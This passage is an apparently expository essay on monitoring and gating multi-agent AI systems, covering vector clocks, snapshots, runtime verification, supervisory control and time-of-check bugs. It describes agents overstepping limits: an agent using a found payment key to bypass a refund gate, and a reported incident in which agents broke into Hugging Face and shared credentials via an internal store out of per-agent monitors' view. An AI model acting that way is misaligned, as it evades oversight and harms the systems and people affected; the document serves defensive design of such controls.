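3. Each message carries the sender's full list of counters, including the count for the sending itself.
4. On receiving a message, an agent adds one to its own counter and raises every other counter to the message's value if that is higher.

One event happened before another if and only if none of its counters is higher than the other's and at least one is lower. In the deployment example, suppose A sent B an alert when the tests began to fail.

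| Event | What happens | Counters (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | The tests start failing, and A sends B an alert | (1, 0) |
| a2 | The tests pass again | (2, 0) |
| a3 | A files a report | (3, 0) |
| b1 | B starts the deployment | (0, 1) |
| b2 | B receives the alert | (1, 2) |
| b3 | B finishes the deployment | (1, 3) |

At b2, B's own counter rises from 1 to 2, and the alert raises B's counter for A from 0 to 1. The counters show that the tests started failing before the deployment finished, since neither counter in (1, 0) is higher than the matching one in (1, 3). But a2 (2, 0) and b1 (0, 1) are concurrent, so the tests may have recovered before the deployment started. B received the alert during its deployment, but the alert may have been late.

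The happened-before relation covers only communication that the logs record. In Lamport's example, someone enters a request on one computer, then telephones a friend who enters another request on a different computer. The system may put the friend's request first because it has no record of the call. The same can happen if a person copies text from one agent's window into another's. Lamport suggests either that the caller give the friend the first request's timestamp, so that the second request gets a later one, or that the system use sufficiently accurate physical clocks.

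### Snapshots of a running group

A *global state* combines one moment from each agent's history with the messages then in transit. We write (i, j) for the state after i of A's events and j of B's. The state (0, 2) is impossible because B has received an alert that A has not yet sent. A global state is *consistent* if every message received in it has also been sent. The counters make this easy to check, because in a consistent state no agent's list shows more events of A than A itself has performed. Of the sixteen combinations here, only (0, 2) and (0, 3) are inconsistent.

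A monitor may need a consistent snapshot of the group while it is still running, for instance to find out whether the agents are deadlocked. Without a shared clock, the agents can't all record their states at the same instant. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) shows how recording at different times can produce errors, using the example of two processes that pass a single token back and forth. For agents, the token might be the only permission to deploy. If agent A records its state while holding the token, and the monitor records the message channel after A has sent it, while the token is in transit, the snapshot contains two tokens. If the monitor records the channel before A sends the token, and A records its state afterwards, the snapshot contains none.

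Their algorithm avoids both errors with a special message called a *marker*:

1. Any agent can begin. It records its own state and then sends a marker on each outgoing channel before any further message.
2. An agent that receives its first marker records its own state immediately and records that channel as empty. It then sends markers on all its outgoing channels before anything else.
3. After recording its state, each agent notes the messages that arrive on its other incoming channels. When a marker arrives on one of these channels, the messages noted so far are the recorded content of that channel.
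4. Once markers have arrived on all channels, the agents send their records to whoever assembles the snapshot.

The algorithm runs alongside the agents' ordinary work. It needs channels that deliver every message in the order sent, and a route from the initiating agent to every other agent. Message delays can be any finite length.

The snapshot may show a state that never occurred. Suppose A records itself, sends its marker, and then sends a message m. B sends its own message before the marker arrives, then records itself. In the snapshot, B has sent its message and A has not sent m. If A sent m before B sent its message, the group was never in that state. But the two sends are concurrent, so the group could have reached that state if the same events had happened in a different order.

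Chandy and Lamport prove that such a reordering always exists. An event is "late" if it follows its own agent's recording, and "early" otherwise. If a late event comes just before an early one, they belong to different agents, and the early one can't be the receipt of a message sent by the late one. That message would have travelled behind a marker, so its receiver would have recorded its state before the message arrived. The two events can therefore change places. Repeating this moves all early events to the front, and the snapshot is the state between the early events and the late ones.

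This makes snapshots reliable for *stable properties*, which stay true once they become true. Deadlock is one, as long as nobody intervenes. A snapshot shows any deadlock that existed when it began, and any deadlock it shows still exists when it ends. A snapshot that shows no deadlock proves only that there was none when it began.

With language-model agents, ordinary code around the model should probably handle the markers, since a model in the middle of inference may not respond for minutes. If an outside service doesn't process markers, the snapshot has to leave out its state or get it some other way.

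### Possibly and definitely

Failing tests are not a stable property, because they can pass again before any snapshot records the failure. *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates* (Cooper and Marzullo, 1991) defines two ways for a monitor to judge such conditions after the fact. A condition *possibly* held if it was true at some point in at least one order of events that fits the record, and *definitely* held if it was true at some point in every such order.

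The grid below shows all global states in the deployment example. A possible history is a path from the top left to the bottom right that moves one cell right or down at each step.

| | Before b1 | After b1: deploying | After b2: deploying | After b3: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a1 | allowed | allowed | impossible | impossible |
| After a1: tests failing | allowed | **rule broken** | **rule broken** | allowed |
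| After a2: tests pass | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| After a3: report filed | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Some paths enter a cell where B breaks the rule, so B possibly deployed while the tests were failing. But a path can also run down the first column until the tests pass and only then turn right, so the log can't show whether B broke the rule. Of the 16 orders that fit the record, 12 include an overlap. The orders need not be equally probable, so the chance of an overlap isn't necessarily 75%.

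One more message could settle whether the deployment and the test failures overlapped. Suppose B announces its deployment at b1 and A receives the announcement while the tests are still failing. In that case, the tests started failing before the deployment finished, and the deployment started before the tests recovered. Whichever period started later began before the other ended, so they overlapped in every possible order of events. If either relation is missing, some possible order places one period entirely before the other. The monitor can therefore check two periods with only two comparisons of counters, without using a grid.

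Which verdict matters depends on how it will be used. Cooper and Marzullo note that an erroneous state that possibly occurred almost certainly indicates a bug, even if this run avoided it. That is enough reason to make deployments check the test status, but not to blame B for what happened. Agents that rarely communicate will produce many possible overlaps and few definite ones.

Cooper and Marzullo also describe a way to detect that a condition *currently* holds. An agent reports to the monitor before any step that could make the condition false, and waits until the monitor has checked. In the example, A could not mark the tests as passing until the monitor had looked for a running deployment. The check takes little computation, but the waiting changes the agents' timing and can make the condition more or less likely to arise.

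#### The cost of searching all global states

To find out whether a condition possibly held, the monitor starts from the initial state and advances one event at a time, testing every consistent state it reaches. To find out whether the condition definitely held, it discards each state where the condition is true and continues only from the rest. If no states remain, the condition was true at some point in every possible history.

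The search time is proportional to the number of global states. Two agents with ten events each have at most 121 global states, and three such agents have at most 1,331. In both cases, this is far fewer than the number of possible schedules. But with n agents and k events each, the number of global states can grow like kⁿ. Ten agents with a hundred events each can have about 10²⁰, and searching them at a million states a second would take about 3.5 million years.

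Agents can reduce the work by reporting only events that might change the condition. In the example, a3 has no bearing on the rule, so A needn't report it. Messages also help, because each one rules out some combinations. Good clocks can help too. *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* finds that, under reasonable assumptions, detection takes less work with real-time clocks than with happened-before. The paper also adds a third verdict, that the condition definitely held in one specific global state, whereas Cooper and Marzullo's "definitely" allows different histories to satisfy the condition in different states.

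### Several monitors with different views

A single monitor may crash or fall behind, and in a large deployment it may not have access to every log. Several monitors can share the work, but each records only part of the activity. If any monitor may crash, the others can't wait indefinitely for information from it, and they face the same limits as the agents in the consensus problem.

Castañeda and Rodríguez (2025), in *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems*, credit Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers with starting the study of such monitors. In their model, the system does not change while each monitor samples its state, exchanges information with the others and answers "true" or "false". All monitors must answer "true" if the system is correct, and at least one must answer "false" if it is not. Fraigniaud and colleagues showed that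 no group of monitors can do this for every property.

Fraigniaud and colleagues then allowed more than two verdicts. The verdicts needed no fixed meaning, but the collection of verdicts had to differ between correct and incorrect situations. Each property has an *alternation number* k, which measures roughly how often the right answer can switch as a monitor sees more samples. For example, if exactly one agent must hold permission to deploy, the first sample may show an agent without permission, the second an agent with it, and the third another agent with it. The right answer then switches from "incorrect" to "correct" and back. The researchers showed that k + 1 different verdicts are always enough.

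Later work with Bonakdarpour and Rosenblueth extended the model to systems that change, for which 2k + 4 verdicts are enough. But the system has to wait before each change until the monitors have finished with its current state, and agents on a live cluster rarely do that.

Castañeda and Rodríguez drop the requirement to wait and get a much more restrictive result. Monitors that may crash and have no limits on delay can decide only properties that don't depend on *real-time order*, which is whether one operation finished before another started. Adding more verdicts, whatever they mean, doesn't remove this limit, and neither does using stronger operations on shared memory. Such monitors therefore can't decide *linearizability*, the common requirement that each operation on a shared object appear to take effect at one instant between its start and its end. They also couldn't decide the rule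 about deployments if it refers to actual times.

They also relax the problem so that monitors can check linearizability. The system attaches timestamps to its responses, and a monitor may raise an alarm about a correct run if it has proof that the same system can produce an incorrect one. Such an alarm resembles a verdict of "possibly", since it reveals a fault in the system without proving that the fault did any harm in that run.

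#### Why no log settles real-time order

Even one monitor with a perfect log can't always tell whether one tool call finished before another started. Rodríguez and colleagues prove this with pairs of runs that the monitor can't tell apart, and such pairs are easy to construct.

Suppose agents A and B each make one tool call through a small program that writes log entries before and after the call. A call starts when control passes to the tool and ends when control returns, but the log doesn't record either moment directly. The log's entries are in the order the programs wrote them.

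1. A's program runs until just before its call ends, and pauses.
2. B's program runs until just before its call starts, and pauses.
3. A's call ends. Immediately afterwards, B's call starts.
4. Both programs continue and write their remaining entries.

In this run, A's call finished before B's started. Suppose a second run is identical except that the two moments in step 3 are swapped, so B's call starts before A's ends and the calls overlap. Neither program reads or writes anything between the two moments, so the log is the same in both runs and the monitor must give the same answer. If it reports that A's call finished before B's started, it is wrong about the second run, and otherwise it misses a true order in the first.

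Adding entries or inventing better timestamps doesn't help, because the swap changes nothing the monitor can read. The error can also involve long overlaps, because in the second run the programs can stay paused for minutes after B's call has started and before A's has ended.

The designer can still choose which error to accept. If the programs write one entry before the call starts and one after it ends, the logged period is longer than the real one. When the log shows A ending before B started, that order is correct, but the log may also show an overlap where there was none. Writing both entries inside the call makes the logged period shorter, so the log shows every true order but may also show A finishing first when the calls overlapped. An investigator who needs to prove that the tests had finished before the deployment began therefore needs entries outside the calls. Rodríguez and colleagues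 also prove that writing both entries before the moments they record, or both after, gives neither guarantee.

The order in which changes took effect often matters more than whether the calls overlapped. A database can record that order reliably if it assigns each change a version number in the same indivisible step that makes the change.

### What agents' logs leave out

A tool log records what an agent fetched and changed, but not which fetched values it relied on. An agent can use a value already in its context (a "fixed premise," as Lyu and colleagues call it) without making another tool call. If an agent reads a database schema at step 5 and writes code for it at step 12, nothing in the log connects the two. An investigator who suspects a stale read has to guess which earlier reads mattered.

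*S-Bus* (2026) tries to fill this gap using ordinary web traffic. Agents read and write shared items through a server, which keeps a version number for each item.

1. When an agent fetches an item, the server adds the item and its version to that agent's list. It does so before the agent receives the response.
2. When the agent submits a change, the server treats the list as everything the agent has read.
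3. The server then applies optimistic validation to the list and to the item being changed.

The agents don't have to declare what they read. In one example, two agents read that a project uses PostgreSQL, and a third then switches the database to SQLite. The first two submit a migration script and tests written for PostgreSQL. The server rejects both changes, which would have gone through without the check for outdated reads, and the agents redo them.

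*S-Bus* tests the system on a planning job in which four agents each designed one part of a data pipeline and read the other parts. With the check off, 590 of 639 submitted changes were based on at least one outdated version. None of the 638 changes accepted with the check on were, but this mostly confirms that the server enforces its rule. The rate with the check off is more informative, though the experiment didn't measure whether the outdated versions made the designs worse.

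In a stress test with 427,308 rejected conflicts, S-Bus accepted no outdated changes, and neither did versions built on PostgreSQL and Redis, another widely used database. The advantage of S-Bus is therefore convenience. The check can also do harm when all agents write to the same item. In 180 such trials, every final text contradicted itself with the check on, compared with 85.6% with it off, because the system kept contributions that a later write would otherwise have erased.

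#### The 74% of reads without a matching fetch

*S-Bus* also measures how many references to shared items don't show up in the traffic. Four agents running GPT-4o-mini worked on coding tasks for 8,400 logged steps and made 128,622 such references. The server had no record of a matching fetch for 73.9% of them, and this share ranged from 51% to 84% across ten groups of tasks.

One passage in *S-Bus* counts a fetch as matching only if it happened in the same step, while another accepts any earlier fetch in the session. The first definition fits the other results better, because when the server kept its list for the whole session, the list contained 99.8% of the items that agents said they had used. If that definition is right, most of the missing reads were values that an agent had fetched earlier and still held in its context.

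The count also depends on exact matches with item names in the agents' output, so it can miss items an agent relied on without naming and include items it named but didn't rely on. In a separate test, a search for names found only 7% of the uses that agents reported, while language models reading the same output found between 59% and 77%. The 74% therefore measures how often names appeared without a fetch, and is only a rough estimate of how often agents relied on something the server couldn't see.

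The agents' own reports aren't reliable either. On a sample of 400 claims and non-claims, a language model rejected 32% of the uses that agents claimed, and a human annotator rejected 49%. These rejections don't show that the true coverage is below 70%, as *S-Bus* concludes, because if the list contains nearly everything the agents claimed, it also contains nearly all the true claims. False claims would mean that the list is too long, so the server sometimes rejects good work over an item that didn't matter. Coverage could be lower if agents relied on items they never reported, but this test can't measure that.

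Another experiment shows that a log can look correct while the agent is using outdated information. When an agent mentioned an item without fetching it, a helper program detected this and fetched the item for it. The server's list then showed the newest version, but the model had already written its answer from the old one. All 20 trials ended in the same corrupted state as trials with no protection. A fetch by surrounding software is evidence about the model only if the result enters the model's context before it answers.

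Even a complete list would cover only what passes through the server. An agent can also learn the schema from a command line, another agent's message or a summary in its instructions. A more complete record would store the exact context for every call to the model, with the source and version of each value in it. That record would show everything the agent could have relied on, just as happened-before shows what could have influenced an event. To find out whether a particular value mattered, someone still has to rerun the model with that value changed, as Khan did with stale reads, and repeat the test enough times to separate the effect from the model's random variation.

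## Which rules can be enforced by blocking actions

A *gate* is a monitor that an action must pass through before it takes effect. It can prevent an agent from deploying while the tests are failing, whereas a log only provides evidence after the deployment has happened. For agents, the gate is usually an ordinary program between them and their tools. If all actions pass through one gate and take effect in the order it admits them, they form a single sequence. The scheduler still chooses which action arrives next, but the gate can refuse it, so any rule the gate enforces holds for every schedule, though there are rules that no gate can enforce.

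### What stopping an agent can achieve

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has nothing to go on except the steps so far. It can't predict what the program will do later or look at what it might have done in another run. Schneider derives three requirements that a rule must meet:

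- The rule judges each run on its own, without comparing it to other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation through in the hope that the program will put it right.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are safety properties, so a halting monitor can enforce nothing else.

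In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can enforce the rule that after the payment, the provider does nothing except serve that customer. The monitor needs only two states, "not paid" and "paid", and in the "paid" state it halts the provider at any other action. A provider that takes the money and then does nothing still obeys this rule. The monitor can't enforce the rule that payment guarantees service. A provider that hasn't delivered yet may still deliver, so the monitor can't establish a violation at any step.

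Adding a deadline to "every refund must go out" makes it a safety property, but doesn't make it enforceable. Schneider points out that a monitor can't stop time from passing. Halting an agent therefore doesn't prevent it from missing a ten-minute deadline. A limit counted in actions is enforceable, because the gate can halt an agent that is about to take its fifty-first action without having sent the refund, although the customer still doesn't get the money.

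Rules against leaks fail the first requirement. An agent's messages reveal something about a customer's file if they would have been different had the file been different, and the monitor can't check this because it observes only one run. The gate can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding all messages once the agent has read the file, but this also blocks harmless messages.

### Holding actions back

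A gate can also block a single action and return an error, after which the agent tries something else. Schneider found that adding this option doesn't widen the set of rules a gate can enforce.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives monitors the further powers of suppressing and inserting actions. A monitor with both powers can replace an action, or delay it by suppressing it now and inserting it later. The paper requires such a monitor to be *sound* (whatever gets through obeys the rule) and *transparent* (runs that already obey the rule keep their meaning).

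A halting monitor can't enforce the rule that an agent which changes anything must eventually write an audit entry. After the first change, the run violates the rule until the agent writes the entry, so halting between the two would make the violation permanent. A monitor that can delay actions can enforce the rule by holding each change in a buffer while responding to the agent as if the change had been made. When the agent writes the audit entry, the monitor releases the changes and the entry together, as in a database transaction. If the agent never writes the entry, none of the changes take effect and the rule still holds.

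The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*, where an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to an acceptable state. These include every safety property and some liveness properties.

A gate that holds actions back until all files are closed may never release them if agents' work overlaps. Suppose the rule is that every file an agent opens must eventually be closed. Agent A opens file 1 and agent B opens file 2. A then closes and reopens file 1, B closes and reopens file 2, and they keep alternating. Every opening is followed by a closing, but after the start at least one file is always open, so the gate holds everything back forever. The gate could release each file's opening and closing as a pair, but that changes the order of the actions, which is harmless only if the two files are unrelated.

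The bigger obstacle to delaying agents' actions is that agents need the real results. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to send an e-mail, wait for the agent to receive a reply, and then decide that the e-mail should never have gone out. The same problem arises when an agent repairs a live cluster, because it chooses each step based on the effect of the last one. Delay suits actions whose results the agent doesn't need straight away. For example, CoAgent holds back payments and e-mails until lower-numbered agents have committed.

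### One refund per order

The rule that each order gets at most one refund is a safety property. Suppose agents A and B both pick up a complaint about order 17 and both decide to refund it. The gate keeps a record for each order, which starts as "open". When a refund call arrives and the record is "open", the gate changes it to "used" and lets the call through. If the record is already "used", the gate refuses the call. The gate checks and changes the record in one indivisible step, so only one of the two agents' calls can get through.

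Since nothing changes a record back, the gate allows at most one call per order, no matter how many agents call or in what sequence. If the gate checked the record in one step and changed it in another, it would allow both refunds in four of the six schedules, as with the stock count.

This argument assumes that the gate can block every refund and that a call that passes has the same effect as a payment. *Supervisory control* deals with cases where such assumptions fail. The theory began with Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). It separates events that a supervisor can block from those it can't, such as a machine breaking down. It also separates events that the supervisor can see from those it can't.

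#### Events the gate cannot block

In their later survey, Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, define a set of acceptable histories as *controllable* if no unblockable event leads out of it. Write K for the acceptable histories, including their beginnings, and L for all the histories that are physically possible. The condition is then:

if s is in K, the event u can't be blocked, and s followed by u is in L, then s followed by u is in K

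Suppose the payment provider pays some time after it receives a call, and the gate can't stop the payment once the call has passed. The history "A's call passes, B's call passes" doesn't break the rule, because it contains no payment yet, but two payments can follow it. The gate therefore has to treat this history as unacceptable and block the second call.

There is always a least restrictive way to block earlier. Ramadge and Wonham prove that any set of acceptable histories has a single largest controllable subset, and they give an algorithm that finds it for finite systems. That subset can be empty, in which case no supervisor works.

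#### Events the gate cannot see

Payments sometimes fail, for instance because the customer's card has expired, and a second refund call should then be allowed. If the provider reports the failure, the gate can set the record back to "open". If the report never arrives, the gate cannot distinguish a failed payment from a successful one, so it cannot allow a second call only when the payment has failed.

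A set of acceptable histories is *observable* if any two histories in it that look the same to the supervisor call for the same decision about the next event. Ramadge and Wonham report that a supervisor can permit exactly the acceptable histories if and only if the set is both controllable and observable. Without the failure reports, the gate has to permit less. It can refuse any second call, which keeps the rule but leaves some customers without a refund. When events are hidden, there may be no single best compromise, because several sets of permitted histories can each allow something that the others forbid.

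#### A path around the gate

Suppose agent B can also run shell commands and finds the payment provider's key in a configuration file. B can then send refunds directly to the provider, and the gate cannot block them. If the gate lets A's refund through and B sends another directly, the customer is paid twice.

If B could use this path only once per order, the gate could still enforce the rule by refusing all refund calls, leaving B's direct refund as the only one possible. If B can use it twice, no gate can enforce the rule, because B can issue two direct refunds even if the gate refuses every call. A feed from the provider that lists every payment would let the gate refuse A's call after B has paid directly, but the gate still couldn't block B's payment after A's call has passed.

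One remedy is to give only the gate the key, so that agents can't send refunds to the provider directly. Another is to have the provider refuse a second refund with the same order number, since every refund has to go through the provider. Even then, the rule covers only what its designer counted as a refund. Schneider warns that a rule about sending messages works only if the designer has found every way to send one, including obscure ones. Similarly, an agent might get around the refund rule by issuing store credit or finding a second order number for the same purchase.

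#### Rules that block each other

Schneider notes that monitors combine easily. If an action has to pass several monitors, the group of agents obeys all of their rules, but it may no longer be able to finish anything. For example, one monitor might require an agent to close an account before it sends the final refund, while another forbids closing an account that is still owed money. Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they prevent the agent from ever sending the refund.

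Ramadge and Wonham call a supervised system *nonblocking* if every history can still lead to a completed task, and they give a test for whether combining two supervisors breaks this property. The test is useful because small supervisors are much easier to build than one large one. In their example of a factory with three machines and a buffer, a single supervisor for all the rules has 96 states and 302 transitions. A few simple supervisors, one of which only counts the parts in the buffer, achieve the same result.

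### Several gates that each see part of the group

One gate for thousands of agents can become a bottleneck, and agents in different companies or data centres may not share a gate. Suppose gate 1 handles agent A's calls, gate 2 handles agent B's, and neither gate has access to the other's traffic. Gate 2 should allow B's refund only if A hasn't made one, but it has no way to check, and gate 1 can't block B's call. The two gates therefore can't enforce the refund rule exactly, although a single gate handling both agents' calls could.

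The condition for success is called *co-observability*. Whenever an event is possible but unacceptable, at least one gate that can block it must be able to tell from its own view that the event is unacceptable. Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think globally, act locally*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for local supervisors to meet a global requirement. Rudie and Willems (1993), in *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems*, state that two supervisors can produce exactly the desired behaviour, with every task still able to finish, if and only if that behaviour is controllable and co-observable. They credit a 1988 paper with solving the case without the requirement that tasks can finish.

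A small change in a rule can decide whether it passes this test. Suppose every deployment must pass both gates, and either gate can block it. Gate 1 can read only the test results, and gate 2 can read only whether an incident is open.

| Forbidden | Can the two gates enforce exactly this rule? |
|---|---|
| Deploying while tests fail *or* an incident is open | Yes, because at least one gate sees a sufficient reason to block |
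| Deploying while tests fail *and* an incident is open | No, because each gate sees a situation in which deploying might be allowed |

Under the second rule, a gate that blocks whenever its own warning is on prevents every forbidden deployment, but also some permitted ones.

Gates can exchange messages to learn what they can't observe directly. Komenda and Masopust, in *A bridge between decentralized and coordination control*, point out that some decentralised problems have no solution without such communication. Before allowing A's refund, gate 1 has to wait for gate 2 to confirm that it will block refunds for that order. If gate 1 only announced A's refund, gate 2 might let B's through before the announcement arrived. If gate 2 doesn't reply, gate 1 can't tell whether it is slow or has failed, so A's refund has to wait.

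#### Limits on finding the gates automatically

Given an exact rule and a finite model of the agents, a program can either produce a set of gates that enforces the rule or prove that none exists. Rudie and Willems showed that checking co-observability for two gates takes time polynomial in the number of states, whereas the earlier method took exponential time. But the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

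Designers often specify only what the agents must remain able to do and what must never happen. *Recent Results on Computational Issues in Supervisory Control* (Rohloff and Lafortune, 2003) surveys which versions of the problem of meeting such a specification a computer can solve. An algorithm exists when there is one gate and no requirement that tasks can always finish. With several gates and that requirement, the problem is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

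Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, found a similar boundary for *joint observability*. Roughly, a system has this property if observers who each record part of a run can always pool their records afterwards and tell whether the run was acceptable. Whether a system has the property can be decided in advance for one observer, but is undecidable for two or more.

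These results mean that no program can decide in general whether suitable decentralised gates exist. A designer can still propose particular gates for a finite model and have a program check them.

### Allowances that need no messages

Suppose ten gates must together keep spending at or below $1,000, and each gate checks purchases against the last total it received. If that total is $900, each gate could approve another $100 before learning of the other approvals, which would bring spending to $1,900.

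A simple alternative is to give each of the ten gates a separate allowance of $100 that no other gate can use. Total spending then can't exceed the $1,000 cap under any schedule, even if messages get lost or some gates crash. Within each gate, checking and reducing the allowance must still be one indivisible step, because several agents may use the same gate.

The drawback is that money can sit unused at gates where no agent needs it. If the agents at one gate need $400 and the others need nothing, that gate refuses $300 of purchases while $900 remains unspent at the other gates. No gate can approve a single purchase of $101, even when the whole budget is available.

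One gate can transfer part of its allowance to another without risking going over the cap if it lowers its own allowance before sending the amount. The receiving gate raises its allowance when the message arrives. The allowances, the money already spent and the money in transit then never total more than $1,000. A lost message leaves some money unusable, and the receiver has to ignore duplicate messages, but a delay can't cause overspending. If the receiver raised its allowance first, both gates could spend the same dollars.

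Bailis and colleagues (2014) defined *invariant confluence*, a general condition for when copies of a database can work without coordination. Two identical copies start in a state that obeys a rule. Each copy can carry out any operations that keep the rule true in that copy, and then the two are merged. If the merged state always obeys the rule, the copies can act independently. If some merge breaks it, no system can guarantee the rule while letting every copy proceed without waiting for the others.

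The answer depends on the operations as well as the rule:

| Rule | Permitted operations | Can gates act independently? |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending is at most $1,000 | Any gate spends from the total | No, since two gates could spend $600 each |
| Total spending is at most $1,000 | Each gate spends from its own $100 | Yes |
| An account balance is never negative | Deposits only | Yes |
| An account balance is never negative | Deposits and withdrawals | No, since two withdrawals could each empty the account |
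| Each order gets at most one refund | Any gate refunds any order | No |
| Each order gets at most one refund | Each order belongs to one gate | Yes |

The last row solves the problem of the two refund gates. Suppose gate 1 handles odd order numbers and gate 2 handles even ones, and A and B send each refund to the gate responsible for that order. Then neither gate needs a record of the other's refunds. Unlike a divided budget, this division lets every permitted refund through while both gates are working. If gate 1 crashes, though, refunds for odd orders have to wait, and gate 2 can safely take them over only if gate 1 can't resume handling them.

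### A gate that demands evidence

Rules for agents' tool calls often concern the state of the system as well as the sequence of calls. For instance, *Claim Plane*'s gate checks declared claims to parts of the code before it allows a write.

*Before Agents Act* (He and Yu, 2026) uses a stricter gate, taken from an earlier design called Cognitive Admission Control. When an agent proposes a risky action, such as switching a database to its backup server, the gate lists what someone must verify first. If the evidence satisfies every item, the gate issues a certificate for that exact action. The certificate expires after a set time and names the versions of the system state it depends on. It works only once, because the gate marks it as used in one indivisible step before forwarding the action.

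All of these are safety rules. The gate can prevent a switch without evidence, but it can't ensure that a failing database gets switched in time.

The main drawback is delay. In He and Yu's example, the gate requires a map of the database servers, a measurement of how far the backup lags behind, and proof that the old main server is cut off. The first two checks take 1.2 seconds each, and the third takes 6 seconds. Even when the checks are well ordered, the switch can't start until 7.2 seconds after the proposal.

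Independent evidence also costs extra. Two checks of the lag cost one cent each, but both read from the same relay and would both be wrong if it stalled, so the gate rejects the pair. Replacing one with a direct query to the database raises the cost from 2 cents to 11 and the time from less than half a second to 2 seconds.

He and Yu contribute a scheduler that chooses and times the checks, partly so that early results don't expire before late ones arrive. In 1,200 simulated cases, it produced valid evidence 1,075 times, compared with 647 for a scheduler that ran checks as early as the constraints allowed. That still left about one proposal in ten without valid evidence. He and Yu generated the cases themselves and say the results are untested in deployed systems, so the figures are weak evidence of how often such a gate would hold up useful work in practice.

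Some checks are themselves risky actions. To find out whether a storage change is reversible, the system might have to briefly freeze a live file system, and the gate requires a certificate for the freeze too. Getting the evidence for that certificate may require another risky check, and so on without end, or two checks may each wait for the other. To limit how long this chain can get, He and Yu sort the checks by risk. They guarantee that the chain ends only if every check has a time limit.

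## Where to place monitors and how much they can review

A gate can prevent a bad action, but every action has to wait for it. The wait is negligible when a short program does the checking, while a check by a language model or a person can take longer than the work itself. Designers therefore let some actions through and check them afterwards, accepting that harm may happen before the check.

### Before the action, after it, or once a day

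Suppose an agent takes 20 actions an hour. A gate that needs two seconds per action delays the agent by 40 seconds an hour. A person who spent five minutes on each action would need 100 minutes to check one hour's work.

Reviewing an action after it happens doesn't delay the agent. But if the verdict takes half an hour, the agent will have taken ten more actions, and other agents may have built on the action under review. A periodic audit checks the state of a system against its rules at fixed times. With one audit a day, a violation goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average, long enough for the agent to take 240 more actions.

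| | Delay for the agent | Harm possible before detection | How the schedule can cause errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Every action waits | None, if the gate judges correctly | The state may change between the check and the action |
| Review afterwards | None | Everything that follows until the verdict | The logs may not settle which of two actions came first |
| Periodic audit | None | Everything that follows until the next audit | A violation may begin and end between two audits |

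Audits, like snapshots, work well for detecting lasting damage, such as missing money, but a nightly audit can miss a customer database that was public for only an hour.

In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) present Google DeepMind's plan for overseeing the agents it uses internally. They recommend delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions and a gate for particularly dangerous ones, such as major cyberattacks. This division is sensible, but an action can become harder to reverse while it waits for review. An edit to a shared file, for example, becomes much harder to undo once fifty agents have relied on it.

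### One monitor for all agents or one for each

A central monitor can compare what different agents do, so it can detect that two of them are refunding the same order. But it has to review all their actions, and 30,000 agents that each take 20 actions an hour produce about 167 actions a second. If a model needs two seconds to judge each action, about 330 copies of it must run at once, and they can compare actions across all the agents only if they share a record. If the central monitor fails, either all the agents stop or they all continue unmonitored.

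One monitor per agent avoids the bottleneck, but each monitor sees only part of the group's activity. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents had used an internal software store as a message board, where they shared attack techniques and leaked credentials. If one agent posts a credential and another uses it hours later, a monitor that follows only one of them misses either the post or the use.

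A layered system can run a check that needs little computation on every action and a more intensive one on whatever the first check flags. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that Anthropic used this approach for classifiers that look for policy violations in model outputs. The extra computation fell from 23% to about 1%. However, the second check can't catch bad actions that the first one misses. If the first catches 90% of bad actions and the second catches 90% of those passed to it, together they catch 81%.

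These comparisons follow from what each monitor can observe. No published experiment appears to test all three arrangements on the same agents.

### The gap between check and use

A gate can correctly approve an action that is no longer acceptable by the time it happens. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits. Two agents each ask to transfer one credit, from different accounts. The gate checks both requests before either transfer goes through, and approves both because each fits the budget on its own. Both transfers then go through, bringing the team's spending to 11 credits.

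Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. The refund gate in the previous section avoided it by checking and changing its record in one indivisible step. Combining the two is harder when the gate and the resource are separate programs, or when a person has to approve the action.

Peng tested 256 scripted transfers that competed for a budget with room for 50. Gates that checked the budget first and acted later let through about 80, while systems that did the check and the transfer together let through exactly 50.

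#### Tying an approval to a version number

The usual repair is to give the resource a version number that rises with every change, and to make each approval valid for one version only:

1. The gate reads the budget at version 41 and approves a transfer for version 41.
2. The agent sends the transfer and its approval to the database.
3. If the budget is still at version 41, the database makes the transfer and raises the version to 42, all in one indivisible step. Otherwise it refuses, and the agent has to ask again.

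In Peng's example, the first transfer raises the version to 42, so the second agent's approval is no longer valid. When that agent asks again, the gate refuses because the team has already spent 10 credits. This holds for every schedule because any change to the budget after the check voids the approval.

*Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) places such a comparison immediately before a command goes out to the network, and the command is refused if the current version can't be read. *Loop Engineering* (2026) applies the idea to human approval of code. Each approval names the approver, the action, the target and the exact version of the code, and can be used only once. If the code changes, the approval lapses, even if the proposal still has the same name.

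The check has to be part of the write itself. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested several methods on 24 cases each. The system should have refused the action in 12 of them. Rechecking the resource just before the write still let 9 of the 12 through, including all three where the change came after the recheck. Services that made the full check inside the write refused all 12.

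Checking the resource's version number isn't always enough. If a manager approves a deployment and then withdraws the approval, the software stays the same, so the version check passes. The service must also confirm that the approval is still in force.

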